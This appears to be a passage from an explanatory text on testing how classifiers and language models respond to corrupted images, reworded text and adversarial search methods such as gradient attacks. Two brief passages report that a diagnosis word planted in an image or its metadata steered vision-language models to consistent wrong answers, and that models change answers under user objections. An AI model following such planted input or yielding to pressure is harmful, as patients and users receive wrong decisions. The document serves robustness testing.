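Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made severity levels standard in computer vision. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of distortion from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each type has five severity levels, giving 75 versions of the dataset, together called ImageNet-C. They asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C, so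 that it would test how models handle distortions not seen in training.

To combine the results, they added up a model's error rates over the five severity levels of a distortion and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E is the model's error rate at each level and A is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 distortions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7. On undistorted images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. ResNet-50's relative advantage was therefore smaller on distorted images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness relative to clean accuracy had barely changed between the two generations.

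They also built ImageNet-P, which tests stability on sequences of gradually changing images, such as a photo that tilts a little further in each frame. Their "Flip Probability" is the share of comparisons in which the predicted class differs. Their "Flip Rate" divides that share by AlexNet's, so it differs from the flip rate defined above. For noise, they compare each altered image with the clean one, but for most other changes they compare each frame with the one before. If the class changes at the eleventh of 31 frames and then stays the same, only one of the 30 comparisons between neighbouring frames shows a change (3%), although 21 of the 30 later frames (70%) have a different class from the original. A person who wants to know whether her own decision would stay the same needs the comparison with the original.

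### Current vision models

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports a score of 31.4 (lower is better) for a large version of Meta's image model DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor was the most robust to these distortions of the models compared.

Part of this progress may come from models having seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that recent models learn from huge collections of web pictures, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. This matters little to a user whose photos are blurred, since she benefits however the model learned to handle blur, but it does matter if her images have a fault that is rare on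 the web, such as an artefact of one particular scanner.

Li and colleagues designed six unfamiliar, artificial distortions, such as cutting the image into bent vertical strips or covering it with stickers of other pictures. They tested 58 models on images from 16 broad classes. One large model classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly, but only 51.2% of those cut into vertical strips and 24.6% of those covered with stickers. The benchmark was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

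Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions. But people and models tended to make mistakes on different images. Their consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A tester therefore can't judge whether the classifier will handle an altered photo by how clear the photo looks to her.

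Evidence on everyday distortions is mixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of distortion, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast, and found them "generally non-robust". They measured how far each distortion shifted a model's embedding, the list of numbers it computes from an image. An embedding can shift without changing the class, but classification accuracy also fell. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes models that combine vision and language as fairly robust to many common distortions, but more affected by noise, motion blur, defocus and snow. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, visibly declines from severity 3 under one type of noise and from severity 4 under another.

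Noise and blur are sensible distortions to try first on a current system. An overall benchmark score can't replace testing with them, because the score depends heavily on which distortions the benchmark includes, as *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues. If several of the included distortions are similar, a model that handles that kind well will look more robust than it is.

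### Results for medical images

Medical classifiers often learn from smaller and more uniform image collections. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two standard networks on images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 66.03% with defocus blur and 40.20% with motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but reached only 40.74% with motion blur, so choosing it instead would not have prevented the drop in accuracy.

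Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as the probability that the prediction stays the same, but their formula compares the prediction with the correct class, so a decision that is wrong from the start counts against the model even if it never changes. Their figures still give a minimum flip rate. If about 91% of the decisions were correct before the motion blur and 40% afterwards, at least 50% must have changed from the correct class to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how strong the blur was, so a hospital can't tell whether its own images are ever that blurred.

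The amount a distortion changes an image is a poor guide to its effect on the classifier's decision. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and distorted the test images. They measured the change with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Blurred images scored 0.827, noisy ones 0.678 and those with altered contrast 0.632. Blur changed the images least but raised the error rate more than noise or altered contrast did.

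### Combined distortions

A decision can pass every test of a single distortion and still fail when two occur together. The clinician's photo has a melanoma score of 0.09, and the threshold is 0.209. Suppose a cooler lamp adds 0.07 to the score and a slight blur adds 0.06. Either change alone leaves the photo below the threshold, at 0.16 or 0.15. If the effects add up, both changes together raise the score to 0.22, and the decision flips. The effects may also reinforce or cancel each other, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

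Random sampling easily handles combinations of distortions in a decision-level check. The technician's program changes both the lamp and the blur in every copy, so the flip rate includes their combinations in the proportions in which they are likely to occur. But the flip rate doesn't show which combination caused the flips. To find that out, the tester has to look at the copies that flipped or test each combination separately.

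Testing every combination of distortions takes a lot of computation when a model is evaluated on thousands of images. Three distortions, each at six levels including "none", give 6³ = 216 combinations, or 2.16 million classifications on 10,000 test images. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that tests only combinations of up to two distortions and predicts the results for the rest. In this example, it runs 91 tests (one with no distortion, 15 with one and 75 with two) and predicts the 125 that involve all three.

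The simplest way to predict a classifier's accuracy on images with several distortions is to multiply its accuracies for each distortion alone. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of images after a change of scale, 80% after a change of contrast and 70% after a blur. If the three effects are independent, it will be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of images with all three changes. If the developer required 70% accuracy, the classifier would pass with each distortion alone but fail with all three. To check whether the effects are independent, the developer can measure accuracy for each pair of distortions and compare it with the product of the two separate accuracies.

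Because distortions often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, instead of relying on multiplication. The random forest learns from the results for single distortions and pairs which severity levels go with correct and incorrect answers, and estimates the accuracy for combinations of three or more. TestifAI also stops a test early once the accuracy settles. By default, it tests images in batches of 100 and stops when the last few results differ by less than 0.005.

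Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks: classifying handwritten digits, small photographs, objects on roads and traffic signs, and judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Leaving out the combinations of three distortions reduced the number of classifications by 58%. With early stopping, the reduction rose to between 62% and 83% on four of the tasks. They reported an error of under 7% when predicting the results for groups of tests, but the largest error was about 11 percentage points for the group in which all three distortions had a severity of at least 3. A model is most likely to fail under those conditions, so a developer should run some of these tests directly. Arif and colleagues also found that adding a modest number of three-way tests improved the predictions.

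TestifAI estimates accuracy over a labelled test set, so its results don't show whether the decision about one applicant or patient would flip. Someone checking a single decision also needs it less, because testing all 216 combinations takes only 216 queries.

### Common mistakes

A distortion can be so severe that it hides the object. *SwordBench* leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because it often obscures what the picture shows. To check that their distorted images could still be classified, Li and colleagues retrained a large model on other photos with exactly the same distortions. Its accuracy on images with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so many of the images it had misclassified still contained enough information to classify them. Automatic quality scores are a less dependable check. Arif and colleagues tried a measure of image realism and found that, of two images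 with the same score, one could be recognisable and the other not.

Severity levels from different tools are not comparable. Hewlett Packard's *Trust-ML* searches for mixtures of natural distortions that mislead a model. At severity 5, its images are clearer than ImageNet-C's but harder to classify. A report that a decision "passed at severity 3" therefore has to name the tool and, preferably, give the distortion's strength in physical units.

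The type of noise can also be unrealistic. Many testers add an independent random value to every pixel, but a phone smooths and compresses a photo before saving it, so the errors in neighbouring pixels are related. A clinician can see the real variation by keeping the phone still, photographing the same mole ten times and comparing the pictures. Distortions can be unrealistically large too. Chuah and colleagues rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees in either direction because they wanted severe changes. Such a test helps a developer find a network's limits, but it exaggerates the risk for a hospital whose images are never more than a few degrees off.

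Testers often vary numerical measurements independently, even when the measurement errors are correlated. Suppose an insurer's classifier rejects applicants whose pulse pressure, the difference between the upper and lower blood pressure readings, is above 60. An applicant has readings of 133 and 80, so her pulse pressure is 53. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 5, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8 because a badly fitting cuff tends to shift both readings in the same direction. If the tester varies the readings independently, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.1, and the flip rate is 16%. If the tester includes the correlation, much of the error cancels out, the standard deviation is 3.2, and the flip rate is 1.3%.

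Treating the errors as independent can also make a decision look more robust than it is. Suppose the classifier used the average of the two readings, and the applicant were 7 units below the limit for that average. Independent errors would give a flip rate of 2.4%, but correlated errors cancel out less, which raises the rate to 7.0%. To estimate the correlation, the insurer needs repeated pairs of readings from the same people, much as Scher and Trügler used the ten versions of each hour's weather.

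## Rewording the input of text classifiers and language models

Text changes in steps, unlike a photo, which can get gradually darker. The smallest edit adds, deletes or replaces one character, and even that can reverse the meaning. A tester who rewords a text therefore has to judge whether each change alters the correct class.

### Changes to a text and what they do to its meaning

Suppose a doctor's practice uses a classifier to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". A patient writes that her chest has felt tight since this morning and that she is not short of breath. The classifier labels the message "routine". To check whether that depended on the wording, the receptionist could try six kinds of change to the message.

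| Change | Correct class stays the same if | Correct class may change if |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | A reader can still recover the word ("chset") | The error makes another valid word or number ("51 mg" for "15 mg") |
| Synonym | The new word has the same sense and strength here | It is stronger or weaker ("agony" for "discomfort") |
| Paraphrase | Every fact and every degree of certainty survives | A detail such as "since this morning" drops out |
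| Swapped name | The name has no bearing on the decision | It carries information, such as where a patient with a fever has travelled |
| Negation | The negated fact is immaterial | The fact matters, as in "I am short of breath" |
| Added sentence | It is irrelevant to every class ("Thank you for your help") | It adds evidence ("My father had a heart attack at 45") |

Typos are part of the ordinary variation in such messages. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites research in which roughly 14% of health-related searches contained typos. Negation, unlike a typo, usually changes what the classifier should do. If the receptionist deletes the "not" from the patient's message, the message describes two warning signs instead of one, and its urgency score should rise. A classifier that reacts to "short of breath" and ignores "not" would give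 both versions almost the same score.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for organising such tests that is adapted from software testing. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are ten language capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, working out who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test. Invariance tests check whether the decision stays the same, directional expectation tests check whether the score moves in the expected direction, and minimum functionality tests check whether the model correctly classifies short, simple texts whose class is known.

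Templates produce the test texts in bulk. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", with four negations, five verbs and ten things, gives 200 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the gaps, and the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that three companies sold to businesses. The table shows how often each failed.

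| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negate a negative statement ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |

The first four rows are invariance tests on tweets about airlines. A test counted as failed only if the class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so the class may have changed more often than the failure rates show. The figures are too old to describe the companies' current products.

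Whether a classifier's answer should change can depend on where the tester makes an edit. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Changing a person's name in both questions should leave the answer the same, but BERT failed this test in 11.8% of cases. It failed in 35.1% of cases when the name was changed in only one question, which means the two are no longer duplicates.

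Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the method helps testers by giving 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find faults in the question classifier. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list and the templates. On average, the unaided group wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing, compared with 10.2 tests and 5.5 faults for the group with the list, and 13.5 tests and 6.2 faults for the group with both. Most of the increase in both tests and faults came with the list, although the templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198. The groups were small, and all participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study doesn't show how well people plan invariance tests. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial classifiers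 devised around 30 tests of all three types and found many faults it had not known about.

Later tools focus more on the wording and format of the whole prompt, the text that a user or operator gives a language model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of these tools and combines their changes: typos and spacing errors, added context, stray characters at either end, and paraphrases. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Both models now have successors, but the results show that spelling and spacing errors still affected large commercial models five years after CheckList.

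### When the instruction is part of the input

To use a general language model as a classifier without training it, an operator writes an instruction that states the policy, lists the classes and specifies the answer format, then appends the message to classify. The model processes the instruction and message as one text, so its decision can depend on any part of it. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity (2026)* found that the template around a question contributed more to the model's raw scores than the question did.

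A patient or job applicant can change only her own text. The operator, or an auditor with access to the instruction, can also reword the instruction, reorder the options and change the answer format. These changes also need to preserve meaning. Flagging "offensive" posts is a different policy from flagging "threatening" ones, so a different decision would not be an error.

Replacing words with synonyms may be the mildest way to test an instruction. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research (2026)*, this shifted a model's annotations by 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points, and rearranging the clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other versions.

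Some of this sensitivity reflects ambiguous texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)* tested 64 versions of an instruction and found that the resulting labels generally differed more on texts that human annotators also disagreed about. A changed label can thus alert the receptionist to a message that two of her colleagues might sort differently. Of the parts of the instruction, explicit classification rules increased agreement with humans the most.

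### Repeating the unchanged input first

Language models usually choose each word of an answer at random, according to probabilities they compute. The operator can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At ordinary settings, a model may label the same message "routine" on one run and "urgent" on the next, so a label that changes after a paraphrase might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same.

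The receptionist should therefore first submit the original message many times. Suppose she runs it 200 times and gets "urgent" instead of the usual "routine" in 20 runs, a flip rate of 10%. She then runs a paraphrase 200 times and gets "urgent" in 26 runs, or 13%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. The difference of 3 points is smaller than its standard error, so she has no good evidence that the paraphrase had any effect. She hasn't ruled one out either, because the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 13%, she would need about 1,800 runs of each version.

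Both rates must use the same reference answer, which here is the usual one, "routine". If the receptionist had compared every run with a single earlier answer that happened to be one of the rare "urgent" ones, 90% of the unchanged repeats would have counted as flips. If she had compared random pairs of runs, they would have differed in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18%, of cases.

Models that read images can have a high baseline rate of disagreement between runs on the same image. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, submitted 52 images of skin lesions three times each to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked whether the lesion was benign or malignant. Depending on the model, the three answers disagreed for 15.4% to 25.0% of the lesions. When three benign-or-malignant answers disagree, two of the three pairs differ, so two random runs on the same image would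 differ about 10% to 17% of the time. A clinician who submits a rotated photo once and gets a new diagnosis therefore can't tell whether the rotation caused the change. When the researchers planted the wrong diagnosis as a single word in the image or its metadata, the answers became almost perfectly consistent, but wrong.

Average scores can hide this randomness. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports similar overall performance in three runs on the same cases, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the 408 labels.

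Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most probable word each time, which removes most of the randomness. Some may remain, so a few repeats are still worthwhile. Alternating between the original and the altered text also helps, because the operator might update the model during the test.

A tester who uses several paraphrases needs to run each one repeatedly. If five paraphrases never flip the decision and five others flip it in 20% of runs, the average is 10%, the same as the baseline, although the wording clearly matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking (2026)* deals with this by separating the variation between texts, between wordings and between repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to wording as an upper bound.

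When a test adds a sentence to a text, the control is the same text without that sentence. Huang and Zhang (2026) used this design in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* to measure how often a user's objection changes a model's answer, with about 760,000 replays on eleven models. The effects were several times larger near a model's decision boundary. A baseline from a clear-cut message therefore doesn't apply to a borderline one, so the receptionist has to get her baseline by repeating the message she is testing.

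### How often rewording flips decisions

The format of an instruction can change a language model's content moderation decisions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models to choose (A) to flag a text as unsafe or (B) to leave it alone, and then swapped the two letters. The texts were about 200 descriptions of moral and immoral actions. With the original letters, OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless texts and missed 80% of the harmful ones. With the letters swapped, it wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2%, so the decision changed for at least 70% of the harmless texts and at least 78% of the harmful ones.

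Randomness can't explain a change of that size, because Hu decoded the decisions without random sampling, and the standard deviation of the error rates across three random seeds was at most 1.2 percentage points. Rewording the policy had a smaller effect on this model, lowering its miss rate from 80% to 50%. Other models were steadier. For example, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 21% of harmless prompts in another set, compared with 16% with the letters exchanged and 24% with the policy reworded. All four models in this comparison were small, so the figures don't apply to larger commercial moderators.

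Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional job candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each résumé in five forms: the original, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the layout errors that arise when software extracts text from a document. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. Changing the form of both résumés altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. For one model, layout errors altered the most outcomes, at 47.2%.

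These figures probably overstate the number of consequential flips. A change from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a flip, and in a fifth of the pairs the candidates are equally qualified, so a small change in score can easily reverse their order. Chen and Xiao also report no flip rate for unchanged résumés. An employer would also have reason to worry about accuracy, since even the best model ranked the stronger candidate higher in only 78.1% of the unequal pairs.

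The order in which a model reads the candidates also affects its choice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four larger open models on 210 résumés, with 20 calls per résumé at temperature zero. When two résumés appeared in one prompt, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé in fewer than half the comparisons when it came first. An employer can submit each pair in both orders and send the pair to a human if the winner changes.

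Roy and colleagues also swapped surnames associated with different Indian caste groups and found no significant overall effect. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply, though. One model scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some gaps were in the opposite direction. With 80 named versions of each résumé, a few large gaps are likely by chance, so an applicant who finds one should have both versions rerun before alleging discrimination.

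In medical triage, the recommended action may be less stable than the diagnosis. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, gave three models six invented three-step emergencies and varied the instruction's tone, urgency, politeness and length. At the last step, the action the model rated most probable differed from the one under the neutral instruction in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Some of these changes are probably random, since the temperature was 0.2, and others may be between actions with almost equal probabilities. Some rewordings, such as those that signal urgency or tolerance of risk, could also justify a different action. Harada presents the results as a measure of stability and draws no conclusion about patient safety.

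Some classifiers are stable only because they hardly respond to the text. *Hatevolution (2025)* found that some hate-speech classifiers had a flip rate of zero because they gave every text the same label. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

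Developers can train a model to answer more consistently when a prompt is reworded. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) took the majority answer across 4 to 15 versions of a prompt and trained the model to give that answer to all of them. Agreement between versions rose by an average of 11.6% on 11 datasets, and a combined measure of precision and recall improved on nine of them. If the majority answer is wrong, this training would make the model give that wrong answer more often.

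### Checking paraphrases for meaning

Testers often have another language model write the paraphrases, because people are slow at it. Its instructions should state what must stay the same. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening (2026)* tells the model to keep all qualifications and the number of roles, and to stay within 10% of the original length. *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)* requires reworded classification instructions to keep the same task and the same permitted labels.

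The tester then has to check the result. Chen and Xiao used a program that rejected any résumé with a missing fact or an unsupported new skill, and 505 of 510 versions passed. Such a program is quick and repeatable, but it checks only the listed facts. It could miss a change from "led the team" to "helped to lead the team", which a recruiter would notice.

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 examples of every type of change on each benchmark. For the changes most likely to damage the meaning, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples of each. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. But GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, and a model may overlook its own mistakes. A different model, or a person who hasn't seen the classifier's answers, would be a more independent judge.

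In moderation tests, a paraphrase can be milder than the original. *What's Taboo for You? (2025)* found that GPT-4o-mini tended to sanitise sensitive sentences when it reworded them. A classifier that flags an insulting post but allows its paraphrase may therefore have judged both correctly. If nearly all the changed decisions go from "flag" to "allow", the tester should compare the tone of the two versions before concluding that the classifier is at fault. Model-written paraphrases can also make a test too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that they may standardise the language, so a classifier could pass the test and still misjudge text written by patients.

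Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for this inspection. One simple score divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain" share four of five words, a similarity of 0.80. "I have chest pain" and "My chest hurts" share one of six, or 0.17. A tester who accepted only rewordings that score above 0.5 would keep the negation, which reverses the meaning, and reject the paraphrase, which preserves it.

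*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) addresses the overstatement for related attacks, which change the explanation of a decision but not the decision itself. Standard measures treat every replaced word alike, so they exaggerate the effect of swapping in a synonym. Burger weights each replacement by how close the two words are in meaning. That correction wouldn't catch an added "not", so the receptionist would still have to read the paraphrases herself.

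## Searching for adversarial samples

Random sampling can show that flips are rare, but a rare flip may still lie very close to the original input. In an adversarial search, an algorithm looks for such a flip by using the classifier's outputs to choose which change to try next. It stops when it finds one or runs out of attempts.

Testers state the search as an optimisation problem, usually in one of two forms. One form asks for the smallest change that alters the class, and the size of that change is the boundary distance. In the other form, the tester fixes a maximum size ε, called the budget, and the algorithm tries to push the classifier away from a class c without exceeding it:

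maximise L(x′, c) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and L is a loss that rises as the classifier's score for class c falls relative to the other classes. With this form, the tester learns only whether the algorithm found a flip within the budget. Repeating the search with larger and smaller budgets narrows down the boundary distance.

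In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) start from inputs that the classifier gets right, so c is the correct class. The clinician with the photo of a mole would have to use the predicted class instead, so her search might find a change that flips a wrong answer to the right one.

### Measuring the size of a change

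The result depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. The two most common measures for images are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 100 of them by 0.1 each gives an L2 size of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. Changing a single value from 0 (black) to 1 (white) gives a size of 1 by both measures. A limit on L2 size therefore allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many, while a limit on L-infinity size caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed.

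Neither measure matches how different two photos look to people. If the clinician moves her camera slightly and the photo shifts sideways by one pixel, many pixel values change a lot, although the two photos look the same. The measures suit loan applications even less, because a change of 1 could mean one euro of income or one year in a job. A tester has to put such features on a common scale first, and the boundary distance depends on the scale she chooses.

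### Why random noise misses nearby flips

A decision can withstand heavy random noise and still flip after a tiny chosen change. For example, a linear classifier might take 10,000 inputs, multiply each by a weight of +1 or −1, add the results to get a score, and approve the case if the score is above zero. One case has a score of 50.

Suppose every input has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the score is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. To flip the decision, the errors would have to lower the score by five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

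An adversary can flip the decision with a much smaller change. Suppose the adversary lowers each input that has a weight of +1 by 0.005 and raises each input that has a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.005, so all 10,000 together lower it by 50, exactly to the boundary, and any larger shift flips the decision. The L2 size of this change is 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5, a twentieth of the random noise's typical size of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

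The adversary's change has a larger effect than the noise because it points entirely along the weights, the only direction that affects the score. The noise has a length of 10, but it is spread over 10,000 directions, so its component along the weights is typically only about 0.1.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. Every row of the table uses noise of 0.1 per input and a score five standard deviations from the boundary, so the random flip rate is the same throughout.

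| Inputs | Score | Typical size of the noise (L2) | Chosen shift per input that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.0005 |

The L2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.5 throughout. An adversary can hide a change of this size much more easily in a photo with a million pixel values than in a loan application with 20 fields, because the change can be spread across more values.

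Random noise tests and adversarial search therefore measure different things, and neither result corrects the other. A flip rate of one in 3.5 million is enough to rule out the clinician's worry about sensor noise, but it is almost no help if she worries that someone has tampered with the photo.

### Following the gradient

For a linear classifier, the adversary can read the best change off the weights. For a neural network, he can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction:

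x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, c))

∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each of its values with +1 or −1. Every input value therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, so the L-infinity size of the change is ε. In the example with 10,000 inputs, this single step gives the best possible change.

Mercolli and colleagues tried the method on a network that outlines the liver in CT scans. They had trained it on scans of 131 patients, and its outlines matched the reference outlines well, with an overlap of 0.857 out of 1. After one gradient step, the scan looked almost the same, but the outline was clearly worse. They show only one scan, so we know that such changes exist but not how often one step is enough.

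One step often isn't enough, because the gradient of a neural network changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, c)))

Here η is the step size, and P is a projection that replaces any value outside the budget with the nearest permitted one. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8 levels, it may take any value from 92 to 108. Three upward steps of 3 levels would bring it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget, because a search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though another permitted input would flip the decision.

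### Searching with scores or labels alone

A tester with black-box access can't compute the gradient, but she can use the classifier's scores to guide a search. She can make a random change to the input, keep it if the score for the current class falls, discard it otherwise, and repeat. Square Attack is a refined version of this random search. Croce and Hein used it as one of several attacks, with 5,000 queries per image, to test 49 published models whose accuracy under attack other researchers had already reported. On 17 of them, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the reported figure.

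Labels give less guidance, since most small changes leave them unchanged. A tester can instead start from an input that the classifier puts in another class and move towards the original. Suppose the clinician's technician has a photo that the classifier labels "melanoma". He blends it half and half with the clinician's photo. If the classifier still labels the blend "melanoma", he adds more of the clinician's photo; if it labels the blend "benign", he adds less. Each query halves the interval that contains a change of label, so ten queries locate one to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two photos. But the boundary between the classes may be much closer to the clinician's photo in another direction.

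*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) searches in many directions at once with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with random inputs that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. In each round, it selects the inputs closest to the original, randomly changes values in some of them, swaps values between others, and discards any that are now in the original class. After a set number of rounds, it returns the closest remaining input.

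The method works on any classifier and needs only its labels, but it uses many queries. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, Sharma and colleagues kept 30,000 candidates for 1,000 rounds, which could mean up to 30 million queries for one image. For a diabetes classifier with eight features, they used 500 candidates and 300 rounds, or up to 150,000 queries. That many queries is feasible for a developer but not for an auditor who has to submit applications through a web form.

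### What a found sample proves

An adversarial sample puts an upper limit on the boundary distance, because it shows that a change of that size can flip the class. If the search finds an altered photo that the classifier assigns to a different class, at an L2 distance of 0.8 from the original, the boundary distance is 0.8 or less. The tester can confirm the flip without trusting the search algorithm by submitting the altered photo to the classifier.

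She should submit the sample in the form the system receives. Most image files store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, and in the example with 10,000 inputs, a shift of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels. If the inputs were pixels and the file format rounded each shift to one level, the score would fall by 39 instead of 50, so a sample that changed the classifier's decision directly would no longer do so once saved as a file. A shift of two levels would lower the score by 78 and flip the decision.

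When a search fails, the most anyone can say is that a specific attack was unable to find an input that flips the classifier's decision, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Such an input may still exist, because the search may have used the wrong step size, stopped too early or relied on a useless gradient.

Rounding can make a gradient useless. If a classifier gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the usual loss has a gradient of zero, and a search that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a model with this problem. It classified 81.30% of its test images correctly, and still classified 79.67% correctly after a gradient search with the usual loss, so it looked almost perfectly robust. When they added other searches, the figure fell to 40.22%.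 Dividing the raw scores by a large constant doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but it restored the gradient and made the first kind of search far more effective.

A tester can catch some of these faults by letting the search change every pixel by any amount. The search can then turn any photo into any other, so it should always find one that the classifier labels differently. If it still fails, the search is broken, and its failure under a tighter limit is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

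### Defences that fell to stronger searches

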